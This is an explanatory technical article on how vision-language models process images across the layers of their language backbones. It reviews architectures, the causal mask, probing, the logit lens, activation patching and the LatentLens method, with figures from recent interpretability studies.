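# Where visual grounding emerges across layers in vision-language transformers

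## How an image and a question meet inside the model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such models can describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines visual grounding as the ability to locate and identify the objects, regions or concepts that a description or an instruction refers to.

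Some models show their grounding explicitly by returning the coordinates of a box around an object, but most answers include no such evidence. When a user asks "What colour is the traffic light?" and the model replies "red", the reply may be based on the few pixels that show the lamp, on the rest of the street scene, or on a guess from the wording alone. To find out which, researchers trace the image through the model's layers, of which there are usually several dozen. They use "grounding" in a narrower sense, to mean an answer's dependence on the image region that the task refers to, and study at what depth this dependence arises. This requires access to a model's internal vectors, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with publicly downloadable weights, mostly with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Larger commercial systems may behave differently.

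### From pixels to visual tokens

In most current VLMs, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a connector translates those vectors, and a language backbone (a pretrained language model) processes them together with the text (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit). LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, is about the simplest example. Newer models have long overtaken it, but researchers still often study its internals. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), for example, uses it as a simple baseline.

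Suppose LLaVA-1.5 is given a photograph of a street crossing. It pads the photograph to a square and rescales it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP (a model that learned to match images with captions), cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The patches then pass through the encoder's layers, where each can draw on all the others. The output vector for a patch over a red lamp therefore already contains information about the pole and the road around it.

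The connector in LLaVA-1.5 is a projector, a small network that converts each image vector into a visual token, a vector of the same width as the backbone's word vectors. The original LLaVA used a single matrix, W. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the conversion as H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is the visual tokens. Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and found that this helped. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that, for a backbone of width 5,120, the projector converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 visual tokens of 5,120 numbers.

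Each visual token stands for one patch, so it is easy to tell which tokens cover an object. A traffic light 28 pixels wide and 70 pixels high, if it lines up with the grid, takes up 2 × 5 = 10 of the 576 tokens. This is harder in other models. InternVL-3.5, the second model family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied, merges each block of 2 by 2 patch vectors into one token, so a single token may cover both a small lamp and the sky behind it. It also cuts the image into high-resolution tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, so the same traffic light appears in at least two places in the sequence.

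The visual tokens now enter the backbone alongside the text. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 the backbone is Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 32 transformer layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes. Every position in the sequence, whether image patch or word, has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer does two things to a vector x:

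x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The feed-forward step works on each position alone. Only attention moves information between positions, so any meeting of image and question has to happen there. Each layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gives the standard formula for one head:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here Q, K and V are three projections of the vectors (queries, keys and values), and d is the width of an attention head. The softmax turns the match between one position's query and every position's key into weights that sum to one, and the attention head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token of its answer from those scores.

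### What the causal mask prevents

The remaining term in the formula, M, is the causal mask, a table of numbers. Its entries are 0 where a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and −∞ where it would attend to a later one. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero. Language models need this mask because they are trained to predict the next word, and the training would be worthless if earlier positions had access to later words. VLMs inherit the mask from their language-model backbone.

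LLaVA-1.5, like most VLMs, places the image before the question, so no visual token has access to the question at any of the 32 layers. For a given photograph, the 576 visual vectors are the same at every layer whether the user asks "What colour is the traffic light?" or "How many cyclists are there?" Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Encoded but Unused* that these vectors encode only what the image supplies. Strictly, they can also draw on any text before the image, such as a system prompt. A visual token can represent a red traffic light but not the fact that the user asked about it.

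The model must therefore link image regions to the task at text positions that attend back to the image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) lists the routes the mask leaves open: from image to question, from image to generated answer, and from question to answer. It also notes that the image and question vectors stay fixed once the model starts generating the answer, so any later change happens at the answer positions. According to the tracing work reviewed in *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), image information enters the question tokens in the early to middle layers and passes from them to the answer.

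The mask has a smaller effect within the image. The visual tokens are ordered left to right and top to bottom. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) observes that the first token can attend to no other patch, while the last can attend to all of them. A traffic light near the top of the frame therefore gets less context inside the backbone than a kerb at the bottom. The encoder has already mixed information between patches in both directions, which should reduce this effect.

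Putting the question before the image lets the visual tokens attend to it, and this does change them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared each patch's vector at layer 18 with the vector the same patch has when the model receives the image alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 with the question last; with the question first it fell to 0.86, and as low as 0.62. The causal mask prevents a question that comes last from affecting the patches, so other text ahead of the image probably explains why the first figure is below 1. Yet the models answered worse with the question first. One reason is that hundreds of visual tokens then separate the question from the answer, and the decline grew with their number. *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that the question tokens can no longer attend to the image. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* addresses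 this by repeating the question after the image, so that the patches can attend to the first copy and the second copy can attend to the patches.

Other designs change the attention mask. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model that applies the causal mask only to the answer. Attention over the image and prompt is unmasked, so image tokens can "lookahead" at the task. Wang and colleagues made a similar change to ordinary backbones during fine-tuning, letting image tokens attend to the question. With the same training data, average performance across 12 benchmarks and three backbones rose by 6.2%. The gain suggests that the usual mask hurts performance, though many models evidently perform well with it.

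However, a model described as using "two-way attention" may not let image tokens attend to the question. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 uses two-way attention within an image and causal attention everywhere else, so its image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows. In the related T5Gemma 2, the image and prompt pass together through a two-way encoder, so the image tokens can attend to the question.

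### Other ways of bringing the image in

LLaVA-1.5 feeds the image into the backbone only once, at the input of the first layer. Whatever a visual token contains at layer 15 is therefore what the backbone has computed from that single input. Three other designs work differently, and each affects how a finding about depth can be interpreted.

Qwen3-VL, a widely used open-weight model family from Alibaba, adds a scheme called DeepStack. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes each through its own small projector, and adds the results to the visual tokens' vectors in the first three layers of the backbone. If a visual property becomes easier to read between layers 1 and 3 of Qwen3-VL, the backbone may have computed it, or DeepStack may have added it from the vision encoder.

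The original DeepStack model used the extra entry points for a different purpose. Its main entry point carries a 336-pixel view of the image as 576 tokens, and four later ones carry a sharper view with four times as many tokens. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry points the answers depend on. They took 64 photographs, recoloured one object in each from red to blue, and gave the altered version either to the main entry point only or to the later ones only. In the original DeepStack model, altering the later entry points changed 63% of the answers about the object, while altering the main one changed 5%. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL share the same basic design but showed the opposite pattern, with 65–74% of answers changing when the main entry point was altered and none changing when the later ones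 were.

Qwen3-VL's later entries can still affect its answers, though. When Du and colleagues gave the later entries of the 32-billion-parameter version a conflicting stripe direction, 20% of answers switched with a clean main image and 81% with a slightly blurred one.

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision feeds the image into the backbone through separate cross-attention layers rather than through the token sequence. In these layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image encoder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a design with one cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer. The image features come from five of the encoder's intermediate layers as well as its last, because Meta's researchers found that encoders of this type lose fine detail about location. Since these features serve only as keys and values, no visual token has a residual stream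 to trace across layers. Image information can enter the text only at the cross-attention layers, so a plot of grounding against depth may well show steps that reflect their spacing.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, found that the cross-attention layers attend to much the same image features from every text position, and that the pattern barely changes from one layer to the next. They could discard about half the features after the first of these layers with little loss on benchmarks. Attention that hardly varies with the text is weak evidence that the model has picked out the object the question is about.

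The last group of models, which includes Chameleon and Emu3, turns the image into discrete codes. A separate image tokenizer assigns each small block of the picture an entry from a fixed codebook, and the transformer treats these codes as additional vocabulary. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, *MoMa* (2024) reports that Chameleon uses 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and *Emu3* (2024) reports 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768. Both models were trained from scratch on text and images together. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) still uses this approach, with one code for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Its tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, not to match images with words.

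A CLIP-type encoder produces vectors that already tend to represent things people can name. A tokenizer's codes are chosen to represent pixels and may not do this, so the transformer itself may have to work out that a block of the image is part of a traffic light. Image information can also reach the text by different routes. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3 most of the usable image information passes through a single token, the one that marks the end of the image, whereas in LLaVA-type models it passes through many visual tokens.

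### What "grounded at layer 15" can mean

If a paper reports that a model grounds the traffic light at layer 15, it could mean that the model encodes evidence about the light at that layer, selects the image region containing it, or uses the evidence to answer the question.

Evidence encoded concerns whether the vectors at a given layer, such as layer 15, contain the fact that the light is red. Veikherman and colleagues divide this into evidence for the object and evidence for its attribute. Both matter, since a street scene may also contain a red car, and "red" helps only if it belongs to the light.

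"Region selected" means that the model has singled out the visual tokens relevant to the question, such as the ten out of 576 that cover the traffic light. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens cannot hold this information because the causal mask prevents them from attending to the question, which comes after them. A researcher has to look at the text positions, such as the word "light" or the last position before the reply, and see what they attend to.

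Visual evidence counts as used if the model's answer would have been different without it, for example if the lamp had been green or the model had lost access to those ten tokens. *Where To Look?* (2026) points out that good performance on a task does not show that the model relied on the relevant region. It therefore measures how much each vision token causally contributes to the output and checks whether the tokens that contribute most overlap the target object.

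A model can encode a visual detail without using it in its answer, and it can answer correctly without having encoded the detail. Veikherman and colleagues open with a model that answers "green" when the light is red. The model may not have encoded the red lamp, or it may have encoded it but not used it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A correct "red" is also ambiguous because it could be a lucky guess. The architecture doesn't require the model to encode the colour, locate the light and use the image to answer at the same depth, so two papers that report different layers for the same model may both be right. For example, the colour could be readable at layer 5, a head could locate the light at layer 14, and the answer could still depend on direct access to the image at layer 20.

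Researchers have four main kinds of tool, and they do not all bear on the same sense of the word.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "red", from a model's internal vectors at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but does not show whether the model uses it.

The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output head directly to an intermediate vector to see which words score highest. If "red" ranks high at a patch over the lamp, that is evidence that the patch's vector encodes the colour in a form close to the model's vocabulary.

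Attention analysis records how much weight a text position gives to each visual token. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) shows how to arrange those weights on the image grid to make a map. The map shows where a head attends, which is evidence about which region the model selects, but it doesn't show what information the head passes on.

Causal intervention changes the model's computation and measures the effect on its answer. One form, attention knockout, blocks attention between chosen tokens. Another, activation patching, copies in a vector from a run on a different image. Of the four methods, only causal intervention directly tests which evidence the model uses.

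Comparing layers across models also requires a common scale, because models have different numbers of layers. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers in the backbone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, layer 15 has a relative depth of 15 / 32 ≈ 0.47. In the 64-layer model that *Emu3.5* (2025) describes, layer 15 has a relative depth of only 0.23, and layer 30 corresponds to LLaVA's layer 15.

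The scale is approximate. Some papers count the input as layer 0 and others start from the first layer's output, which shifts values by 0.03 in a 32-layer model, so small differences between papers mean little. Zero on this scale is the input to the language backbone. In LLaVA-1.5, the image has already passed through a 24-layer encoder by that point, and the encoder may have done some of the work of finding the traffic light.

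## What is localised before the language model begins

Researchers disagree about how much localisation happens in the vision encoder and projector, before the first language layer runs. They disagree partly about what "location" means, since a single vector may no longer encode its own position in the grid even when the vectors together still encode which object is on the left.

### Reading a patch's position layer by layer

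Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could predict an image token's row and, separately, its column in the patch grid from that token's vector alone. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of the encoder, on the projector's output and on each layer of the language backbone. They used 50,000 ImageNet images for training and 10,000 for testing.

The classifiers read position well from the early encoder layers but mostly failed on the last ones, both in LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and in InternVL-3.5's encoder. In the language backbone, accuracy started low, rose quickly and peaked around layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-7B (relative depth 0.38), layer 13 of 40 in LLaVA-13B (0.33) and layer 7 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B (0.19).

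Training on captions is a likely reason that CLIP loses position information, since a caption such as "a traffic light at a crossing" is true wherever the light appears in the image. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) found the same decline with its own linear probes, whose ability to predict position approached zero in the deeper encoder layers.

The loss matters less than one might expect because the projector keeps the tokens in order. The vector over a red lamp reaches the backbone at a fixed place in the sequence, even if the vector no longer encodes its row. In LLaVA-1.5 each row is 24 tokens long, so image token 300 is in row 12 and column 12, counting all three from zero (300 = 12 × 24 + 12). The backbone seems to depend on this order. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens at its input, LLaVA-7B's score for drawing boxes around objects fell from 35% to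 2%, while its score for naming them did not fall.

To turn a sequence into a grid, the backbone must also determine where the rows end. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that it uses the corners of the image as anchors. The projector's output keeps a strong position signal at the four corners, and the classifier is most accurate there even at the best language layer. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy maps don't prove it, because LLaVA-1.5's grid never changes size and the backbone could have learned the row length in training.

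*Geometry without Position?* (2026) trained small probes to predict row and column from frozen features, and recovered position from nearly all the vision transformers it tested. The main exception was the Swin family, whose design emphasises relative position within small windows. Whether a study finds position may therefore depend on the encoder and the probe. It also depends on the scoring, because a classifier that is always one column off has zero accuracy even though its input clearly separates left from right.

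Two studies of image classifiers found that information about what a patch shows, as distinct from where it is, survives until very late. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), patches keep their own information until the last layer, which mixes them so thoroughly that a single patch's output can be used to classify about 76% of images correctly. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) found that in a 12-layer classifier, object boundaries were easiest to read at layers 5 and 6 and distance from the camera at layer 8, and both became much harder to read at layer 12. LLaVA-1.5 avoids the worst of this loss by taking its features from the second-to-last encoder layer.

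### How the layout of a scene gets through

Coarser information about layout can pass through the projector intact. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used pictures of three coloured squares in a line and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. They trained linear probes on the squares' tokens straight after projection, using just 90 images. On 30 test images, the probes distinguished the left, middle and right squares almost perfectly. They also labelled background tokens above and below the left square as "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips.

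To test whether the model uses these strips, Cui and colleagues replaced the left and right strips with vectors from a second picture, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the ordering information changed. Qwen2-VL-7B then named the square on the other side. Replacing only the squares' own tokens did not reliably do this, so a good part of the information about a square's position is in tokens outside the square.

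The backbone can rebuild the squares' order when the encoder's output lacks it. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the centre of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Accuracy dropped a lot but stayed above chance, which was one in three. With these replacements, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of 28 did change the answer. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source of ordering information and the backbone is a backup. They found similar behaviour in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families.

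Cui and colleagues also added the probes' directions to every visual token in ordinary photographs. This raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 60% to 82%, and Gemma-3-4B's from 53% to 72%. Random directions raised them only to 65% and 57%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they tuned the strength of the change for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose it on separate data.

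Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude instead that the language model reconstructs position and does not rely on the encoder for it. The two findings may be compatible, because the teams studied different models and tested different tasks. Drawing a box requires exact coordinates, while "left of" requires only the order of a few objects. An encoder could easily blur the coordinates and still preserve the order.

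### Which patches affect the encoder's output

Instead of probes, *Where To Look?* uses activation patching inside the vision encoder. The method is easiest to follow in CLIP, which gives an image and a text query a similarity score, s. It takes three runs. The clean run uses the original image, and the corrupted run uses a version with added noise. The patched run also uses the noisy image, but restores the clean vector for one token t at one layer l. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that this restores:

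Γ(l, t) = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

If the clean score is 0.30, the corrupted score 0.20 and the patched score 0.25, then Γ is 0.5. A value near 0 means that restoring the token makes little difference, and a value near 1 means that it returns the score almost to its clean value.

Each token also gets an intersection over union (IoU) score, which is the area its patch shares with the box around the target divided by the total area the two cover. The correlation between Γ and IoU at each layer measures the extent to which the influential patches are those on the target.

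For CLIP, the overall correlation was 0.062 over 100 image–query pairs. It rose slightly in the later layers but stayed weak throughout, so the encoder's causal activity was not clearly concentrated on the target at any layer. The same procedure gave similar results on DeepSeek-VL, Qwen-2.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-2 and SmolVLM. Correlations ranged from 0.001 to 0.091 with one type of corruption and from −0.022 to 0.052 with blurring. Some individual tokens still had large effects. In LLaVA-1.5, the most influential token had an average Γ of 0.95 under the first type of corruption.

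These numbers are preliminary, and the overlap measure probably understates the alignment. A patch that lies wholly inside a box 20 patches in area has an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05. *Where To Look?* presents a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049 as an example of poor alignment, but that token could be entirely on the target. Differences in box size across images also add noise to the correlation. However, other highly ranked tokens had no overlap with the target at all, which box size cannot explain.

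Patching one token at a time also misses information that is spread over many tokens, and Cui and colleagues found that ordering information is stored this way. The object's own patches can still matter later on even if the correlation inside the encoder is weak. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing these patches at the language model's input did far more harm than removing random ones.

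### What probes recover about 3D objects

It is just as easy to read too much into a weak probe result, as experiments from October 2026 show. The researchers used computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 cubes, each pictured from two opposite sides. For each of 14 frozen vision encoders, including those inside Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, they averaged all the patch vectors of each view and trained linear probes on the averages to answer questions about 100 objects.

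A probe can score well by luck even when there is nothing real to learn, so they also retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. They used the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded as the reference.

The probes recovered some properties accurately but not others. In the six encoders with detailed results, their estimates of how many floors of an object were visible had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.93 with the true number, against a reference of at most 0.10. They predicted whether an object had a column above a given height with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, against a reference of 0.60. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) For most encoders, the probes predicted whether the silhouette was symmetrical no better than the shuffled reference. They recovered the exact number of cubes of every colour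 for at most 3.5% of objects.

The encoders do retain the colour counts, although that last figure alone suggests otherwise. A probe that could learn which patches to attend to, trained on 800 objects, recovered the exact counts for 62% of test objects from Qwen3.5-27B's encoder and 45% from Gemma4-31B's. A linear probe on averaged features recovered only 21% and 15%, despite slightly more training data. Counting red cubes requires classifying each patch before adding up the results, which is impossible once the patches have been averaged.

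The amount of training data mattered as much. With 200 training objects, the attention probe on Qwen's encoder got 15% right, hardly better than the 12% from averaged features. With 400 it got 42%, and accuracy was still rising at 800. The counts could also be recovered after the connector, where the same kind of probe reached 65%. Qwen3.5-27B itself, which had no training on these objects, gave the right counts for 3% of them.

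Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained their position classifiers on single tokens from plenty of images, so neither averaging nor a shortage of data explains their result. But the classifiers were linear, and the last encoder layers could still contain position in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### Changing the layer that the language model receives

If different encoder layers hold different information, a model's answers should depend on which layer it receives. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) tested this by training a small LLaVA-style model 24 times, once on each layer of CLIP.

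Reading text in images needed the deep layers. On one text-reading benchmark, scores stayed at or below 11% for the first 11 layers and reached 34% at layer 23, the layer usually used. Scores on spatial tasks were higher at slightly earlier layers. Layer 18 beat layer 23 by 3 points on CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations and depth, and layer 17 beat it by 1.4 points on RefCOCO, where the model locates an object from a description.

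The spatial advantage is less solid than the text result. Layer 24 also beat layer 23 on CV-Bench, by 2.4 points, so layer 23's low score may just reflect an unlucky training run. With more training data, layer 18's lead shrank to less than a point. Chen and colleagues got better results by combining layers. A model that received layers 3, 18 and 23 beat the layer-23 model on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

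In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed the output of different encoder layers to two trained models, LLaVA-Video and Video-LLaVA, without retraining them. Across seven benchmarks, another layer beat the default in 13 of 14 cases. That count is weak evidence by itself, because the best of two dozen layers will nearly always beat any one layer chosen in advance, and the margins were mostly under 2 points. Still, the projectors had been trained on the default layer, which should have favoured it. The largest gap was 3.3 points, for Video-LLaVA on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, where layer 20 of its CLIP encoder did best. LLaVA-Video uses a SigLIP encoder (trained, like CLIP, on images and captions), and its last layer was the best on all five still-image benchmarks. The advice to avoid the last layer therefore applies to CLIP, but not to vision encoders in general.

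### No access to the question

In all these standard designs, the encoder and projector have no access to the question either, so they can't select a region based on what the user asked. Even in the CLIP tracing experiment, the query has no effect until the finished image vector is compared with the text.

The same limit applies to the choice of layer. A model with one fixed encoder layer passes on the same features whether the user asks it to read a street sign or count the cyclists, although Chen and colleagues found that these tasks work best with features from different depths. Passing on several layers, as Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision do, makes it less likely that needed information is missing, but the language model must still find the part of the image that the question is about.

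## What image tokens encode at each depth

Researchers can train a probe to track one property of a visual token, such as position or colour, through the layers of the language backbone, but they must first choose the property and collect labelled examples. The logit lens requires neither step because it applies the model's own output head to each vector.

### Reading a patch as a word

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 for text-only models. If W is the output head, a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, and h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, the lens multiplies the two and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

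p(i, l) = softmax(W · h(i, l))

Each score is the dot product of the patch's vector with one word's row in W, so a word scores high when the vector points in that word's direction.

Suppose, as a toy example, that vectors had only two numbers and the vocabulary only three entries: "plate" with the row (2, 0), "white" with the row (1, 0), and a meaningless code fragment, "_status", with the row (0, 2). A patch over a plate might then change like this:

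| Layer | Patch vector | Scores (plate, white, _status) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1, 0.5, 3 | 11%, 7%, 82% |
| 16 | (1.5, 0.5) | 3, 1.5, 1 | 74%, 16%, 10% |
| 24 | (2.5, 0.5) | 5, 2.5, 1 | 91%, 7%, 2% |

At layer 2 the top entry is noise, and by layer 16 it is "plate". The layer-2 vector already has a component in the "plate" direction, but a larger component in another direction keeps "plate" from ranking first. A word can therefore rise to the top because its own component grew or because a competing one shrank.

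Veikherman and colleagues report similar results for a real plate. In LLaVA, visual tokens from inside the plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. In the same model, however, tokens over a hat and a bowl decode to "hat" and "bowl" in the earliest layers, and to "red" and "glass" later. Three objects are too few to establish a trend, but they show that objects don't all become readable at the same layer.

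If "plate" ranks first for a patch, the patch's vector points towards that word more than towards any other. This does not show that later layers use this information, or that the answer would change without it. It also cannot show that LLaVA has selected the plate for the task, because the causal mask prevents the patches from attending to the question. The word may not even come from the picture, which a researcher can check by repeating the reading on a blank image.

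### Object patches in LLaVA

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, were among the first to apply the logit lens to visual tokens. Before using it, they tested whether information about an object is located in the tokens that cover it.

The researchers used 4,318 photographs, each with one small target object. They kept a photograph only if LLaVA-1.5 named the object correctly in the original and failed once noise covered it, which excluded cases where the model could guess the object from the scene. At the input of the backbone, they then replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. The table gives the share of previously correct identifications that became wrong after this replacement in three tests: describing the image, saying whether the object was there, and answering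 a question such as "What is on the bed?" The last test used a separate set of 100 images.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradient-based scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

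Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours did far more damage than replacing a slightly larger number of random ones. It also did more damage than replacing the 40 tokens that a standard gradient-based method rated most important to the answer. LLaVA can evidently name an object without the background patches that have unusually long vectors (last row). A language model might have relied on these patches because, in earlier work on vision transformers, they seemed to store information about the whole image.

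Adding the neighbouring patches, though, more than doubled the damage in all three tests, so a good part of the information about an object lies just outside its outline. The vision encoder probably puts it there when it mixes information between patches. A reading from only the object's own patches will miss this information.

For the lens analysis, Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs with much larger objects. At each layer, they counted the object's patches whose top word was the object's class. In each image's best layer, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches matched. The best layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, a relative depth of about 0.78.

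Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the 23.7% figure. The strict scoring lowers it, because a patch on a sweater that decodes to "swe", the start of the word, counts as wrong if the labelled object is a person. Some patches decoded to details such as "diam", apparently for a diamond pattern, and others to Chinese or Korean words for "year" and "month". The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many patches encode something sensible, but it is better evidence that some patches do. This was not obvious in advance, because LLaVA is trained to predict words only in the text of the answer, not at image patches.

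The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B, with 253 photographs, gave only 6.5%, and the best layer was again late (25.1 of 29, or 0.87). The low figure could mean that this model's patches encode objects less clearly, or that they encode them in a form that its output head doesn't pick up.

A word decoded from an image token need not matter to the model's answer. In one example from Neo and colleagues, a picture of several apples, background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description. The numbers still appeared in the lens afterwards, so the backbone had apparently produced them from other tokens. To find out when the model does draw on object tokens, Neo and colleagues had to block attention to them.

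### Comparing patches with words in context

Readings from late layers suggest that the backbone gradually translates images into language. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) draws this conclusion by comparing visual tokens at the model's input and output. At the input, the vocabulary entries closest to a visual token were unrelated strings such as "_DM" and "_status", with cosine similarities of about 0.1, but at the output the words often matched the image patch.

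However, the output head may be poorly suited to reading early layers, because training fits it to the last layer's output. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) makes the related objection that when a word appears in the logit lens, the lens cannot show whether the vision encoder and projector had already supplied the meaning or the backbone added it. The paper instead compares each visual token with the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the backbone.

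A weakness of input embeddings is that they represent words in isolation, before any layer has processed them, whereas a visual token has already passed through a vision encoder when it reaches the backbone. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares visual tokens with words that the model has already processed in context.

One method for interpreting visual tokens passes about three million short image descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model. It stores each word's vector at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of any vocabulary entry per layer. It then computes a visual token's cosine similarity with every stored vector and retrieves the five closest. These can come from any stored layer, so a visual token at layer 1 may match a word at layer 16. A patch over a clock tower might return "clocks" together with the phrase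 around it.

The researchers tested 15 VLMs. They built nine by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and training only the projector, on detailed captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each model and layer, they sampled 100 patches, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the five retrieved words related to the patch. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' own labels in 84% of 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68).

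Averaged over all models and layers, the judge found 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine models built for the study, the share interpretable with the logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers. It then rose steeply in most of them, reaching 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models, but didn't rise much in three. With LatentLens, the share was 60–85% at nearly every layer of nearly all nine models, starting from the input.

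Those three models are hard to explain if the logit lens measures what the patches encode, because Krojer and colleagues' models as a group produced reasonable captions. With Llama 3 and DINOv2, for example, the logit lens averaged 7% and LatentLens 77%. The tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction to the logit lens at each layer, raised the score by about two points in one of four models and lowered it in the other three.

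### Is the late emergence real?

The late rise is at least partly due to the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues checked which layer's text vectors best matched the visual tokens. Visual tokens at the input of the backbone matched text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, better than those from the early layers. They call this the "Mid-Layer Leap" and also found it in all six existing models. An early visual token thus resembles a word that the model has already partly processed, rather than the raw input words or output words that older methods compare it with.

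Visual token vectors also change less across layers than the logit lens suggests. In the nine models with frozen backbones, a visual token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. If a patch's vector has barely changed by the middle of the network, the backbone is very unlikely to have done much in those layers to identify what the patch shows.

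In one model, visual tokens came to match language during training first where the image enters the backbone, which fits this account. After about 8,000 training examples, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable at the first two layers measured, but only 17% were at the deeper ones. By 48,000 examples, both figures were about 75%.

Results from frozen backbones may overstate the case for ordinary models, most of which also train the backbone on images. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the similarity of visual tokens to their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers, so the backbone transforms them heavily. LatentLens still found the model's visual tokens interpretable more than half the time on average, but they could encode quite different information in late layers than in early ones.

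The 68% score also depends on a lenient standard. A reading counts as interpretable if one of its five words is related, and the judge accepts words for abstract associations or for things elsewhere in the image. Words for something visible in the patch itself made up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the interpretable readings. The 68% therefore can't be compared with Neo and colleagues' 23.7%, for which the top word had to be the exact class.

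A second concern is that LatentLens has an advantage because it can only return words from image descriptions, whereas the logit lens can return punctuation and code fragments. But with the same descriptions, LatentLens scored only 12% after the first 800 training examples, when the projector had learned almost nothing, so this advantage explains a small part of the result.

The six existing models varied widely. Molmo-7B averaged 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged between 55 and 62%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged only 33–35%. The last two results contradict Krojer and colleagues' claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model and layer, and the researchers do not yet have an explanation.

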